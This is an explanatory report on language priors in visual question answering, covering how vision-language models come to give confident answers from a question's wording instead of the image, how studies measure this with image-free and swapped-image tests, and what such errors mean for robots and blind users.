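# Language priors and confident wrong answers in visual question answering, and their safety consequences for robots

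## How visual question answering works and what counts as a wrong answer

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a question in ordinary language about an image or video. For example, someone photographs a kitchen and asks "Is the stove off?", and the system answers "yes". Blind people can use such a system to learn what is in front of them, and a robot can use one to decide what to do next. However, a system can also produce a fluent, confident answer from the wording of the question and statistical patterns in its training data, and that answer looks the same to the reader as one based on the image.

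Much of the research goes back to *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015), which introduced the first large dataset for the task. The researchers showed people photographs and asked for questions that would stump a "smart robot", then collected ten answers to each question from other people. Nearly nine answers in ten were a single word. A machine's answer earns one mark if at least three of the ten people gave exactly that answer. If fewer did, it earns a third of a mark for each person who gave it. An answer therefore counts as wrong when it doesn't match what people said. People who saw the image scored only 83.30% by this rule, partly because they can reasonably describe the same wall as "white", "tan" or "off-white".

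Under such a rule, a system that replies "there is no food here" gets no credit unless the human annotators said so too. Later tests often use a language model to judge replies, and they differ in how they score a refusal. *HallusionBench* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to sort replies into correct, incorrect and uncertain, and gave credit for an uncertain reply only when no image was supplied. Anyone comparing scores from two tests needs to know which scoring rule each one used.

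### Two designs

The 2015 system was a classifier that chose from a fixed list of the 1,000 most frequent answers in the data. One neural network turned the image into 4,096 numbers, and another turned the question into 2,048. The system converted each set to 1,024 numbers, multiplied the two sets position by position, and passed the result through further layers that gave each answer on the list a score. A function called softmax then turned the scores into probabilities that sum to one, and the system chose the answer with the highest probability.

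The list covered 82.67% of the answers people had given, so the model could not produce the rest. The softmax matters more here because it makes the probabilities sum to one across the list, so some answer always ranks highest, even when the photograph has nothing to do with the question.

A current vision-language model takes images and text as input and writes text. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a typical one, which consists of a vision encoder, a small connecting network called a merger, and a large language model. The encoder cuts the image into small squares, or patches, and computes a list of numbers for each. The merger converts those lists into the format the language model uses for tokens, the words and word fragments in which it handles text. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains that in the earlier Qwen 2.5 VL, the patches then sit in the language model's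 input just as text tokens do. The language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, adds one token to the answer, and repeats until the answer is complete.

Images lose detail when a model converts them into visual tokens. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma 3 divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches, then averages them down to 256 visual tokens, so each token covers a square 56 pixels wide. Commercial models work on a similar scale. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Vision*, each visual token in Claude models covers a square 28 pixels wide, and an image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels takes 1,296 tokens. Recent Claude models shrink a photograph of 3,840 by 2,160 pixels to 2,576 by 1,449 before processing it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses squares 32 pixels wide. The small print on a medicine bottle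 across the room may fill only a few of these squares.

The main difference between the designs here is which answers they can produce. The classifier could not answer "I can't see any food in this picture" unless that sentence was on its list. A vision-language model can generate the sentence, but nothing in its architecture makes it do so. If the wording of the question makes "top" a likely next token, the model may well answer "top" instead.

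### The language prior

Write *q* for the question, *i* for the image and *a* for an answer. A system that uses the image answers from p(*a* | *q*, *i*), the probability of the answer given both. A system that ignores the image answers from p(*a* | *q*), the probability given the question alone. The second is an average of the first over all the images that might accompany the question, weighted by how often each one does:

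p(*a* | *q*) = Σ p(*i* | *q*) × p(*a* | *q*, *i*), summed over images *i*

The language prior is the tendency to give the answer that p(*a* | *q*) favours, whatever the image shows. The resulting loss in accuracy is the gap between answering from p(*a* | *q*) and answering from p(*a* | *q*, *i*).

Long, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Language Prior of LVLMs by Contrasting Chain-of-Embedding*, give the example of a model that is asked the colour of a banana and may confidently answer "yellow" when the banana in the image is green. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95 of every 100 photographs paired with this question show a yellow banana. A system that always answers "yellow" would score 95% but be wrong about every green banana, so it would be no help to someone who wants to know whether the fruit is ripe.

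A model can legitimately use the question to narrow down its answer. In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) separate two things a question supplies, which are what to look for and what sort of answer would make sense. "What colour is the plate?" rightly rules out "tennis". The problem arises when the model also chooses the colour from the question alone. They describe models of the time overwhelmingly answering "white" to questions about colour, "2" to "how many" and "yes" to "is the". Some questions can be answered without the image, such as Guan and colleagues' example of whether New Mexico is larger than Texas, which a model can answer without a map. So a small gap between the two probabilities is a bad sign only when the answer depends on the image.

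Long and colleagues call the language prior a latent property with no gold-standard measurement, so researchers use indirect measures. *Overcoming Language Priors in Visual Question Answering with Adversarial Regularization* (2018) proposes two, the score of a "blind" model that receives only the questions and the change in a model's confidence when the image is added.

By the first of these, answers in the 2015 dataset were very easy to guess. The best blind version of the classifier scored 50.39%, and adding the image raised that to 57.75%. The image didn't help with questions that begin "Is there", where the classifier scored 86.50% without it and 86.37% with it. People answering without the image scored 40.81% overall, about ten points below the blind classifier, which, unlike them, had trained on hundreds of thousands of the dataset's answers.

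Newer models depend on the image far more than that, at least on harder questions. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (Singla, Garg and colleagues, 2026) tested six small open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) on questions from existing benchmarks. The models got 40–69% right with the image and 5–9% without it. Many of the questions were about charts and printed text, which are hard to guess, so the drop is partly due to the choice of questions. These scores also don't explain why the models still got 31–60% of the questions wrong when they had the image.

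### Four kinds of wrong answer

The following examples, all invented, come from one kitchen.

| Kind of error | Scene and question | Answer given | Correct reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misread image | Six pills lie on the counter. "How many pills are there?" | "Five" | "Six" |
| Answer taken from the question | A green banana lies in the bowl. "What colour is the banana?" | "Yellow" | "Green" |
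| Absent object reported as present | The stove is bare. "What is on the stove?" | "A kettle" | "Nothing" |
| Unanswerable question answered anyway | A milk carton stands with its date to the wall. "Has the milk expired?" | "No" | "I can't see the date" |

Guan and colleagues call the pill error a "visual illusion" and the banana error a "language hallucination", meaning a conclusion drawn without visual input. The kettle error, reporting an object that is not in the image, is usually called object hallucination. An unanswerable question, such as the milk question, is one that the given image or video does not contain enough information to answer. The right response is abstention, which means declining to answer or saying that the image does not show what was asked.

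Many unanswerable questions are false-premise questions, which assume something untrue about the scene, such as the presence of an absent object. *Toward Unsupervised Realistic Visual Question Answering* (Zhang, Ho and Vasconcelos, 2023) reports that a baseline system answered "desk" when asked "What are the jars sitting on top of?" about a picture with no jars.

That answer belongs in three rows of the table. The question was unanswerable, the reply implies that there are jars, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the word "desk" to statistical association. The rows overlap because two of them describe where an error comes from and two describe what the scene lacks. They are still worth separating because the remedies differ. A sharper photograph or a closer crop may well fix the pill count, but it won't fix the answer about the jars.

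The developers' warnings mostly concern misreading what is in an image. Anthropic and OpenAI both caution that their models give approximate counts and may misinterpret rotated images, and OpenAI adds that its models may produce incorrect descriptions. Neither company lists questions about things that are not in the picture as a limitation.

One wrong answer is rarely enough to identify the kind of error. A model that calls a green banana "yellow" may have relied on the question, or the photograph may have been taken under a yellow lamp. Telling these cases apart requires a second trial with something changed, so Guan and colleagues edited many of their images by hand and asked the same questions about the original and edited versions.

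### What "confident" can mean

People call a wrong answer confident in three senses, and a system can be confident in one sense but not the others.

Confidence can mean a high output probability. In a classifier, this is the probability of the winning answer, which Zhang and colleagues used as their baseline for deciding whether to trust a reply. It was high for both answerable and unanswerable questions. A vision-language model assigns a probability to each token, so an answer of three tokens at 0.9 each has a probability of about 0.73. The probability of a single answer is also split among different phrasings, such as "yellow", "it's yellow" and "a yellow one". A high probability for "top" means only that "top" is the likely continuation, not necessarily that the model has detected any food.

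A user can also ask the model how sure it is on a scale from 0 to 100, and it may write "95". The model generates that number in the same way as the rest of its text, so the number can also be wrong. Whether to trust it depends on the model's calibration, which is how closely its stated confidence matches how often its answers are correct. If a model is well calibrated, about 95 of every 100 answers that it marks "95" are correct.

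The last is prose that expresses no doubt, such as "The milk is fine" with no number attached, which is what a blind user listening to a phone gets. Singla and colleagues describe this as a silent failure, because an answer without visual support looks identical to a correct one until the image matters. The short-answer format also leaves little room for doubt. The 2015 annotators were told to answer matter-of-factly in a brief phrase, and they recorded whether they thought they were right in a separate question.

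A single accuracy figure is not enough to describe a system that can abstain. Suppose a household robot faces 100 questions, 20 of them unanswerable. It declines 15 of those 20, and also 5 that it could have answered. Its abstention recall, the share of unanswerable questions it declines, is 75%. A robot that declined every question would have perfect abstention recall but would be useless, so coverage, the share of all questions answered, also matters. This robot's coverage is 80%. If 12 of its 80 answers are wrong (5 to unanswerable questions and 7 ordinary mistakes), its risk, the share of given answers that are wrong, is 15%.

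### The food and the cat

Zhang and colleagues propose a test set and a training method for rejecting unanswerable questions. Their paper opens with a picture of a robot about to cut something. The first panel shows a cake, and when asked "What food on the table should we cut?", the robot's VQA system answers "cake". The second panel shows a cat and no food, but when asked "Which side of the food should we cut?", the system answers "top".

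This is an illustration, and Zhang and colleagues report no robot that cut or tried to cut an animal. It is still useful to examine because it involves most of the ideas above.

The question has the false premise that there is food in the image, so the correct reply was that there is no food to cut. The question also asks for a side, which leaves only a handful of plausible answers. With no food in the image to help choose between them, the system falls back on p(*a* | *q*) and returns the side that the training data most often pairs with cutting food. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is "top" perhaps because the data contain many cakes, but they did not measure this.

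The answer "top" gives no sign that the system has mistaken the cat for a cake, so a person reading a log of the robot's answers would find nothing odd in it. The cat would be harmed only if another part of the robot treated "top" as confirmation that food is present, selected the nearest object as the food, and moved the knife without a further check. How likely that is depends on how the robot is built.

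In embodied question answering, a system answers questions about a place from what a robot has seen there or goes to look at. The answer is in words, so a person or a program could check it before the robot acts on it. A vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. If it is told to cut the food, it may produce no answer to check, and the first sign that the instruction rests on a false premise could be the movement of the arm.

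## Why systems answer from the question instead of the image

The system that answered "top" about a picture of a cat may have picked up that habit from its training data. Such habits can also come from the way a network learns and from the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. Some of the evidence for these causes comes from experiments in which researchers changed the suspected cause and measured the effect on the answers. The rest is weaker, because it is correlational or comes from networks that did a different task.

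### People asked about what they could see

The question writers for the 2015 dataset could see the photograph, and Agrawal and colleagues told them to ask something that any human could easily answer by looking at it. This steered them towards asking about things that were in the picture. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) points out that people asked "Is there a clock tower in the picture?" only about pictures that had a clock tower.

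The first few words of a question therefore give away a lot. Goyal and colleagues report these figures for the 2015 dataset:

| Question begins | Most common answer | How often it is correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Is there a clock" | "yes" | 98% |
| "Do you see a" | "yes" | 87% |
| "Is the man standing" | "no" | 69% |
| "What sport is" | "tennis" | 41% |
| "How many" | "2" | 39% |

*Quantifying and Alleviating the Language Prior Problem in Visual Question Answering* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) gives the last figure as 31% for the training set, perhaps because the count covers a different part of the data. According to *Yin and Yang* (2015), always answering "yes" gets 68% of yes/no questions right, and a network given only the question gets more than 78% right.

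Some of this skew comes from the world, not the question writers. For each question, Goyal and colleagues showed workers 24 similar photographs and asked them to pick one that would change the answer. The workers found none for 22% of the questions. One of their examples is "What color is the banana?", since few photographs show bananas that aren't yellow.

A single training example can have the same effect as a frequent answer. In *Ask Your Neurons*, Malinowski, Rohrbach and Fritz (2015) trained two versions of a system on questions about indoor scenes, one with the images and one without. When asked "How many burner knobs are there?" about a stove with four, the version without images answered "6", the only answer it had seen for that exact question in training, where the question was about a different image. The version with images answered "4". When asked "What is on the stove?", the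 version without images correctly answered "tea kettle", but it would have given the same answer for a bare stove. Over the whole test, the version without images scored 17.15% and the version with images scored 19.43%, so the images added very little.

Guo and colleagues found that when models from 2016 and 2017 got a "how many" question wrong, they most often answered "2", "1" or "3", which are also the most frequent answers in the training data. This correlation doesn't establish that the frequencies cause the wrong answers. *Reducing Language Biases in Visual Question Answering with Visually-Grounded Question Encoder* (2020) describes a model trained on data in which most questions beginning "Do you" had the answer "no". The model usually answered "no" to them whatever the image showed. In the 2015 data, the answer to questions beginning "Do you see a" is usually "yes", so the habit seems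 to come from the data rather than the words themselves.

Goyal and colleagues provided causal evidence by changing the data. They paired most questions with a second, similar photograph that had a different answer, and retrained three models on a sample of the new set about as large as the old one. These models scored 1.6 to 1.9 points higher on the new test questions than the same models trained on the old data. A version that received no images gained only 0.07 points, so nearly all the improvement must have come from using the images better. The gain is modest, though the new data were still not perfectly balanced. When Agrawal and colleagues later made the answer frequencies differ between the training and test sets, every model they tried scored far lower.

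### Frequent answers are the quickest to learn

Networks probably don't learn to use the image first, which makes skewed data matter more. The reason has to do with the loss, the number that training reduces step by step. For a classifier, the usual loss on one question is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the correct answer.

In an invented dataset, the answer to "What colour is the plate?" is "white" 80% of the time and "blue" 20% of the time. An untrained classifier that spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 answers has a loss of −ln 0.001, or 6.91. If it learns to assign a probability of 80% to "white" and 20% to "blue" for every plate, its average loss falls to 0.50. This removes 93% of the loss without using the image, and the classifier has to tell one plate from another only to reduce the remaining 0.50.

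Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues studied this early phase in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024). The "optimal constant solution" is the single output that gives the lowest average loss when produced for every input. For squared error, it is the average of the correct outputs. The researchers proved that deep linear networks, which are stacks of layers without any non-linear step, learn this constant first if they have bias terms. A bias term is a number that the network adds regardless of the input.

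The proof relies on such a network learning the strongest patterns in its data first. A bias term strengthens the pattern that all the examples share, which is the average answer, so the network learns it before the patterns that distinguish between examples. The researchers observed the same phase in convolutional networks that classified images, and in people who spent three days learning a category task. Linear networks without bias terms did not show this phase on the main task, although correlations between the inputs could make it reappear.

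None of these networks answered questions about images. Applying the result to VQA also takes an extra step, because a language prior favours a different answer for each kind of question rather than one constant answer. *Overcoming Language Priors in Visual Question Answering with Adversarial Regularization* supplies that step, arguing that if the question alone is enough to identify the likely answer, a model can learn to ignore the image with little increase in training loss.

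Experiments on other tasks with two inputs fit this account. *Characterizing and overcoming the greedy nature of learning* (2022) reports that training on both inputs together led many networks to rely on one and ignore the other. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) reports that deep linear networks eventually overcame a poor early balance between their two inputs, but ordinary non-linear networks did not. If VQA models behave the same way, better data may help less when it is introduced late in training.

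### How an answer without evidence can be confident

The invented plates also show why a missing object doesn't necessarily lower a system's confidence. Suppose that the system considers only white and blue. Before it uses the image, the odds are 80 to 20, or 4 to 1, in favour of white. Bayes' rule says how the image should change them:

odds after the image = odds before the image × likelihood ratio

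The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable this image would be if the plate were white than if it were blue. In a dim photograph of a bluish plate, the evidence might favour blue by 3 to 1, a likelihood ratio of 1/3. Multiplying the prior odds of 4 by 1/3 gives new odds of 4 to 3 in favour of white. "White" is therefore still the more probable answer, with a probability of 4/7, or 57%.

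| Image | Evidence for blue over white | Odds of white to blue | Answer and probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bluish plate in dim light | 3 to 1 | 4 to 3 | "White", 57% |
| Blue plate in good light | 76 to 1 | 1 to 19 | "Blue", 95% |
| No plate | 1 to 1 | 4 to 1 | "White", 80% |

If there is no plate in the picture, the picture gives no evidence for either colour, so the odds don't change. The system is then more confident about the colour of a missing plate than about the colour of one it can barely see. A rule that trusts answers above 75% confidence would accept the answer about the missing plate and reject the one about the dim plate.

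One of the two errors is easier to justify than the other. Answering "white" at 57% is a reasonable guess in a home where plates come in the same proportions as in the training data, but a bad one where they're all blue. Answering "white" when there is no plate is wrong in any home, and it happens because the calculation omits that possibility.

Suppose we add that possibility and give "there is no plate" a 1% chance before seeing the image, leaving white and blue at 4 to 1. If the image is 1,000 times more probable without a plate than with one of either colour, the probability of "there is no plate" rises to 91%. But if it starts at zero, it stays at zero however clear the image is. The 2015 question writers asked only about things they could see, so training on their questions did little to teach a model to give the third possibility any probability.

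Real networks only approximate Bayes' rule, and the colours in a picture without a plate can still influence the answer. The example therefore shows how a system can be confident without evidence, but not how often this happens.

### Later training can favour answering

Developers first train the language model inside a vision-language model on text. Long and colleagues attribute the language prior mainly to this stage, because it involves far more data and computing than the training with images. That is plausible, but they didn't test it by changing the text. A direct test would be to train two models on the same images and text, except that one model's text omits every mention of yellow bananas, and compare their answers about green bananas.

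The next stages teach the model how to respond. In instruction tuning, it learns from examples of requests and good replies. In preference training, it learns from pairs of replies in which one is marked as better. If nearly all the good replies contain an answer, the model learns to give one.

Scoring can also encourage systems to guess. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer or an abstention earns 0. A guess with a 57% chance of being right earns 0.57 points on average, and one with a 5% chance earns 0.05, so any guess that might be right scores better on average than abstaining. If a wrong answer instead loses 1 point, a guess scores worse on average than abstaining whenever its chance of being right is below 50%.

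The causal evidence for this effect comes from mathematics problems in text, not from questions about images. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) found that reinforcement finetuning, which reinforces the answers that earn a reward, could cut the rate at which language models refused unanswerable problems by more than 80%. Making 10% of the training problems unanswerable restored much of the lost refusal, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems.

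*When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (Suresh, Dayal and colleagues, October 2026) provides the closest evidence for images. It reports that InternVL3-8B, an open-weight model, declined to answer only 26.6% of questions that were unanswerable from the image. When an instruction before the question told the model to refuse if the image didn't contain enough evidence, it declined 65.5%. The images and questions were the same, so in many cases the model was able to decline but answered by default.

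Some of the increase may come from a general readiness to refuse rather than from detecting what was missing, since a vaguer instruction to refuse any request that "should not be answered" raised refusals by 30.9 points without mentioning evidence. An unrelated instruction about harmful requests added only 6.3 points.

Suresh and colleagues also compared versions of their models that had been trained further, using both example replies and preferences. Refusals rose more than they did with instructions, although some replies combined a refusal with an attempted answer. So preference training doesn't inevitably make a model answer everything, because its effect depends on which replies the training data favour. Neither Suresh and colleagues nor Shi and colleagues measured how much the ordinary training of a commercial vision-language model reduces abstention.

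### Where the image enters the computation

Researchers have also looked inside trained models to see when the image begins to affect an answer. The language model inside a vision-language model is a stack of layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token.

In September 2025, Long and colleagues ran the same questions through each model with and without the image. At each layer *l*, they measured the cosine distance *d*<sub>*l*</sub> between the last token's hidden states in the two runs. The model uses these hidden states to choose the next token, and the distance is zero when they point in the same direction. The researchers then split the questions by whether removing the image changed the model's answer.

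In the early layers, the average distance was about the same for both groups. From a certain layer onwards it was clearly larger for the questions whose answers changed. Long and colleagues call this layer the visual integration point, *l*\*. Their "total visual integration" estimate for a single question is the average distance from that layer to the last layer, *L*:

TVI = (*d*<sub>*l*\*</sub> + … + *d*<sub>*L*</sub>) / (*L* − *l*\* + 1)

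For example, if a model had five layers with distances of 0.02, 0.03, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30, and its integration point was the third layer, the estimate would be 0.20. A low value means the image hardly changed the later computation, which suggests the answer came mostly from the question.

They found an integration point in all 60 combinations of 10 models and 6 benchmarks, though its position varied between models. It was layer 18 of 28 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and layer 9 of 32 in the older LLaVA-v1.5-7B.

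The test of whether the estimate predicts correct answers used two benchmarks with images that contradict expectations, such as a Statue of Liberty holding a sword. The table gives Spearman correlations with correctness, which compare rankings; 1 would mean perfect agreement.

| Measure | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, VLind-Bench | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ViLP | InternVL3-8B, VLind-Bench | InternVL3-8B, ViLP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
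| Total visual integration | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Attention to the image | 0.09 | −0.04 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| Change in output without the image | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.56 |

The estimate does best in every column, though only narrowly in the last. These correlations probably make it look better than it is. On images that contradict expectations, a model that ignores the image will usually be wrong, so any good measure of image use should track correctness. On ordinary questions, a model can be right with a low estimate because the answer was easy to guess, or wrong with a high one because the object was tiny or partly hidden. Long and colleagues describe both kinds of failure.

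The integration point is also less definite than its name suggests. If removing the image changes the answer, the hidden states near the output must differ, so part of the gap between the two groups follows from how the researchers formed them. They checked this by pairing text-only questions with irrelevant photographs, which gave much lower estimates than ordinary visual questions. They also chose each integration point by eye. When an automatic rule moved Gemma-3-4B's from layer 20 to layer 16, the correlation with correctness stayed at 0.80. The distance across the later layers seems to be the useful part, and the exact starting point matters little.

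Most of this evidence is correlational, but Long and colleagues also tested the effect of increasing Qwen2.5-VL-7B's attention to the image while it was answering. Their estimate of image use rose almost fourfold, from 0.038 to 0.144, but accuracy rose only from 50.00% to 52.33%.

The estimate also rose steadily during the instruction tuning of LLaVA-v1.5. Training on questions about images can therefore increase a model's use of the image, even if it also teaches the model to answer every question. The rise also suggests that an early reliance on text isn't entirely permanent. Outsiders can't check whether the same holds for the leading commercial models, because the method needs access to hidden states.

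A model may use the image and still invent an answer that the image doesn't support, such as the date on a side of the milk carton it can't see. *Visual Dependence Does Not Imply Answerability* (Kim, Song and Lim, 2026) tested InstructBLIP, an older model, by covering the part of each image relevant to the question. This lowered the model's confidence in its original answer by 0.143 on average, against 0.026 for covering a random area of the same size. But the size of the drop did not help distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones. It ranked an answerable question above an unanswerable one 50.04% of the time, about what chance would give, and probes of the model's hidden states did little better.

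### How image information reaches the answer

Within each layer, components called attention heads copy information from some tokens to others. In *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) investigated which heads carry information from the image to the answer. They asked ten open-weight models to name the main object in a photograph and blocked the image information passing through particular heads, which makes their evidence causal.

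When the researchers blocked one head at a time in LLaVA-1.5-7B, no single head accounted for more than 5% of the effect in 80% of cases, perhaps because other heads compensated. They therefore blocked many different sets of heads and fitted a linear regression that predicted the score of the correct answer from which heads were left unblocked. In every model, the regression explained more than 77% of the variation on average. The heads that mattered were mostly in the middle and later layers, and similar objects tended to depend on similar heads.

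Kim and colleagues also found that the image information went mainly to the last few tokens of the prompt, which mark the start of the assistant's reply, and very little went to the words of the question. When they let the important heads pass image information only to those last tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B, the model kept 97.7% of the answer's score. They infer that the content of the question reaches these tokens first, and that the heads then retrieve image information to match it. If so, the model may already have a likely answer when the image information arrives, which would fit the plate example. However, nobody has shown that this order causes the language prior.

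Accounts differ on how image information reaches the answer. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which it travels through the text in between, and other work in which it passes directly from the object's tokens to the final token. Their own result is closer to the direct route, except that several tokens receive the information instead of one. They also found that some useful information came from background tokens.

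Studies also disagree about attention weights, the numbers that set how much each head draws from each token. Many studies treat a head with high weights on the image as one that uses the image. Kim and colleagues found no significant correlation between a head's weights and its importance, and Long and colleagues found that attention to the image was a poor guide to correctness in three of the four comparisons above. Yet when Long and colleagues increased that attention, accuracy rose slightly. Attention to the image may help without reliably indicating that the model has used the right part of it. A heat map that shows a model attending to the stove is therefore weak evidence that its answer about the stove came from the image.

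The head experiments cover only one easy task. Kim and colleagues chose a question whose wording gives no hint of the answer, and they kept only photographs that the models named correctly. Their results therefore describe how image information reaches the answer when the model is right. Finding where that information gets lost would require running the same experiment on cases where the model is wrong, such as when it calls a green banana yellow.

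## Testing whether the answer depends on the image

Measuring hidden states requires access to a model's internals, but anyone who can send a system images and questions can run simpler tests. A tester can remove the image, or replace it with one that has a different correct answer, and see whether the reply changes. Someone who can retrain the system can also change which answers are common in its training data. The results need careful interpretation, because the answers to a set of questions can be easy to guess even for a model that reads images well.

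### Taking the image away

Question-only baselines date back to the first large VQA dataset, where a classifier given only the question scored only about seven points below one that also received the image. In 2019, Thomason and colleagues applied language-only baselines to embodied question answering. A good language-only score is more of a problem in that setting, because a robot that can answer from the question alone doesn't need to explore its surroundings.

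Unlike the 2015 classifier, a current vision-language model can reply that there is no image, so removing the image also tests whether it gives that reply.

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, March 2026) tested this by sending models questions without any images. The question set, Phantom-0, has 200 questions in 20 categories. One question is "What is the license plate number shown?" GPT-5 judged the replies, counting each as a "mirage" unless it mentioned the missing image or expressed some doubt. The models tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages in more than 60% of cases on average.

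The replies were often specific. Gemini 3 Pro gave a licence plate number, "BYR 3342", and the state, Texas, and counted 98 people in a crowd. When asked what tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle.

The mirage rate depends heavily on the prompt. When Asadi and colleagues added an instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, which is common in evaluations, most models produced mirages 90–100% of the time. Consumer apps produced fewer mirages than developer interfaces, but adding "Number of attachments: 1" to the message brought the apps to similar rates. If a blind person's photograph fails to upload, the app may therefore describe a photograph it never received.

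Phantom-0 measures how a model handles a missing image. It doesn't measure what the model does with an image that arrives, so Asadi and colleagues also ran six existing benchmarks with and without their images and calculated a "mirage score":

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images × 100%

On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of 1,730 college-level questions with four options each, GPT-5.1 answered 829 questions (47.9%) correctly without the images and 76.0% with them. Its mirage score is therefore 47.9 / 76.0, or 63%. Four models averaged mirage scores of 70–80% across the six benchmarks. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, and the medical benchmarks were towards the top.

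Asadi and colleagues also state that in every case the accuracy without images was greater than the accuracy the images added, which would put every mirage score above 50%. Some counts elsewhere in their paper don't fit this. Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 32.1% of questions about microscope images without the images (335 of 1,042) and 68.8% with them, a mirage score of 47%. The counts may come from a separate run.

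Part of any mirage score is luck. Random guessing among four options gets 25% right, so a model that guessed at random without images and scored 76% with them would have a mirage score of 33%. If we subtract 25 points from both of GPT-5.1's scores, the ratio falls from 63% to 45%. Luck has a larger effect on yes/no questions.

Newer models show the same problem. *CueClash* (November 2026), which tests judgements about how objects are arranged in three dimensions, reports that Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 81.7% with the image and 46.5% from the text alone. That is a mirage score of 57%, even though 46.5% is about what coin-tossing would give. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 50.3% from the text alone.

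The wording of the prompt also affects the score. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess, it scored lower on all three benchmarks they tried than when they left the image out without telling it. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse in 23 subject categories, better in 5 and equally well in 2. They suggest that a model behaving as though it has an image picks up patterns in the questions that it doesn't use when asked to guess, though they didn't test this directly. Asking a model to guess can make a benchmark seem harder to answer without images than it is, so it is better to leave the image out and keep the prompt unchanged.

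Some of those patterns probably come from the benchmarks, which are public. Without images, Gemini 3 Pro scored higher on two medical and biological tests when the prompt included the benchmark's name.

### A guessable test or a model that ignores images

Asadi and colleagues fine-tuned a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions and answers about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On held-out questions from the same benchmark, it outperformed every leading vision-language model they compared it with, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

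This result shows that many of the answers can be predicted from the questions and answer options alone. It doesn't show that the other models ignored the X-rays, or that a text-only model can do a radiologist's job, since the model had trained on 100,000 of the benchmark's questions and the radiologists had not.

A high mirage score supports the same limited conclusion. Of the invented plates, 80% are white and 20% are blue. Suppose a model reads the colour of every plate correctly when it has the photograph and answers "white" when it doesn't. It scores 100% with the images and 80% without them, so its mirage score is 80%. That is at the top of the average range that Asadi and colleagues found, even though the model uses every image it is given. A model that always answered "white" would have a mirage score of 100%.

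Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (October 2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, define two quantities that separate these cases. One is a property of the questions:

β = *H*(*A* | *Q*) − *H*(*A* | *Q*, *V*)

Here *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and *A*, *Q* and *V* are the answer, question and image. β is how much the image reduces uncertainty about the answer once the question is known. For the plates, β is about 0.72 bits, compared with 1 bit if white and blue were equally common. If β is small, a model can score well without images.

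The other quantity, *G*, is a property of the model and measures how much its answer probabilities differ, on average, when the same question comes with two different images. The difference is calculated as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. *G* is therefore zero only for a model whose answers never depend on the image. β is the same for the perfect plate reader and the model that always answers "white", but *G* is zero only for the second.

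Testing a model without the images mostly measures how guessable the questions are, which varies widely. Across the ten subject areas that Ahmed and colleagues used, images added between 1.2 and 77.3 points to accuracy. A model's mirage score on one set of questions is therefore a poor guide to its score on another.

Asadi and colleagues propose a remedy called B-Clean. It runs all the models under comparison without images, removes every question that any of them gets right, and then compares the models on the remaining questions with the images restored. The table shows accuracy with images before and after this cleaning.

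| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMMU-Pro (college subjects) | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

The first row is good evidence that these models use images. GPT-5.1 failed all 428 remaining MMMU-Pro questions without the images and got 67.1% of them right with them. Its answers vary from run to run, so luck may explain some of the improvement, but it is unlikely to explain most of it. A model can therefore have a mirage score of 63% on a benchmark and still rely on the image for many of its answers.

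The microscopy row is much worse, with GPT-5.1 scoring 15.4% when random guessing among five options would score 20%. The images rarely corrected an answer that the text had led it to get wrong. The model may have kept to its guess or misread the microscope image, and this test can't distinguish between the two.

B-Clean also removes many questions that do require the image. If three models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right on 58% of the questions (1 − 0.75³), and B-Clean would remove all of those. So B-Clean's removal of 75% of MMMU-Pro doesn't mean that 75% of the questions can be answered from the text. Asadi and colleagues advise using the cleaned scores only to compare the models that took part in the cleaning.

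Replacing the image with a useless one is a more direct test than removing it. Ahmed and colleagues asked each question four times: with the right image, a black one, a different one of the same kind and an unrelated one. They tested ten models they could train, such as Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Gemma-3-12B. Before extra training, the models treated the useless images as if they were the right ones in 45.0–88.2% of cases.

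Replacing the image with a different one of the same kind is the test most relevant to a robot, which might answer from an old camera frame of the same kitchen. It is also the hardest to score, because the wrong image may also show what the question is about. Two people checking the replies disagreed on 46 of 140 such cases, compared with 13 of 140 for black images.

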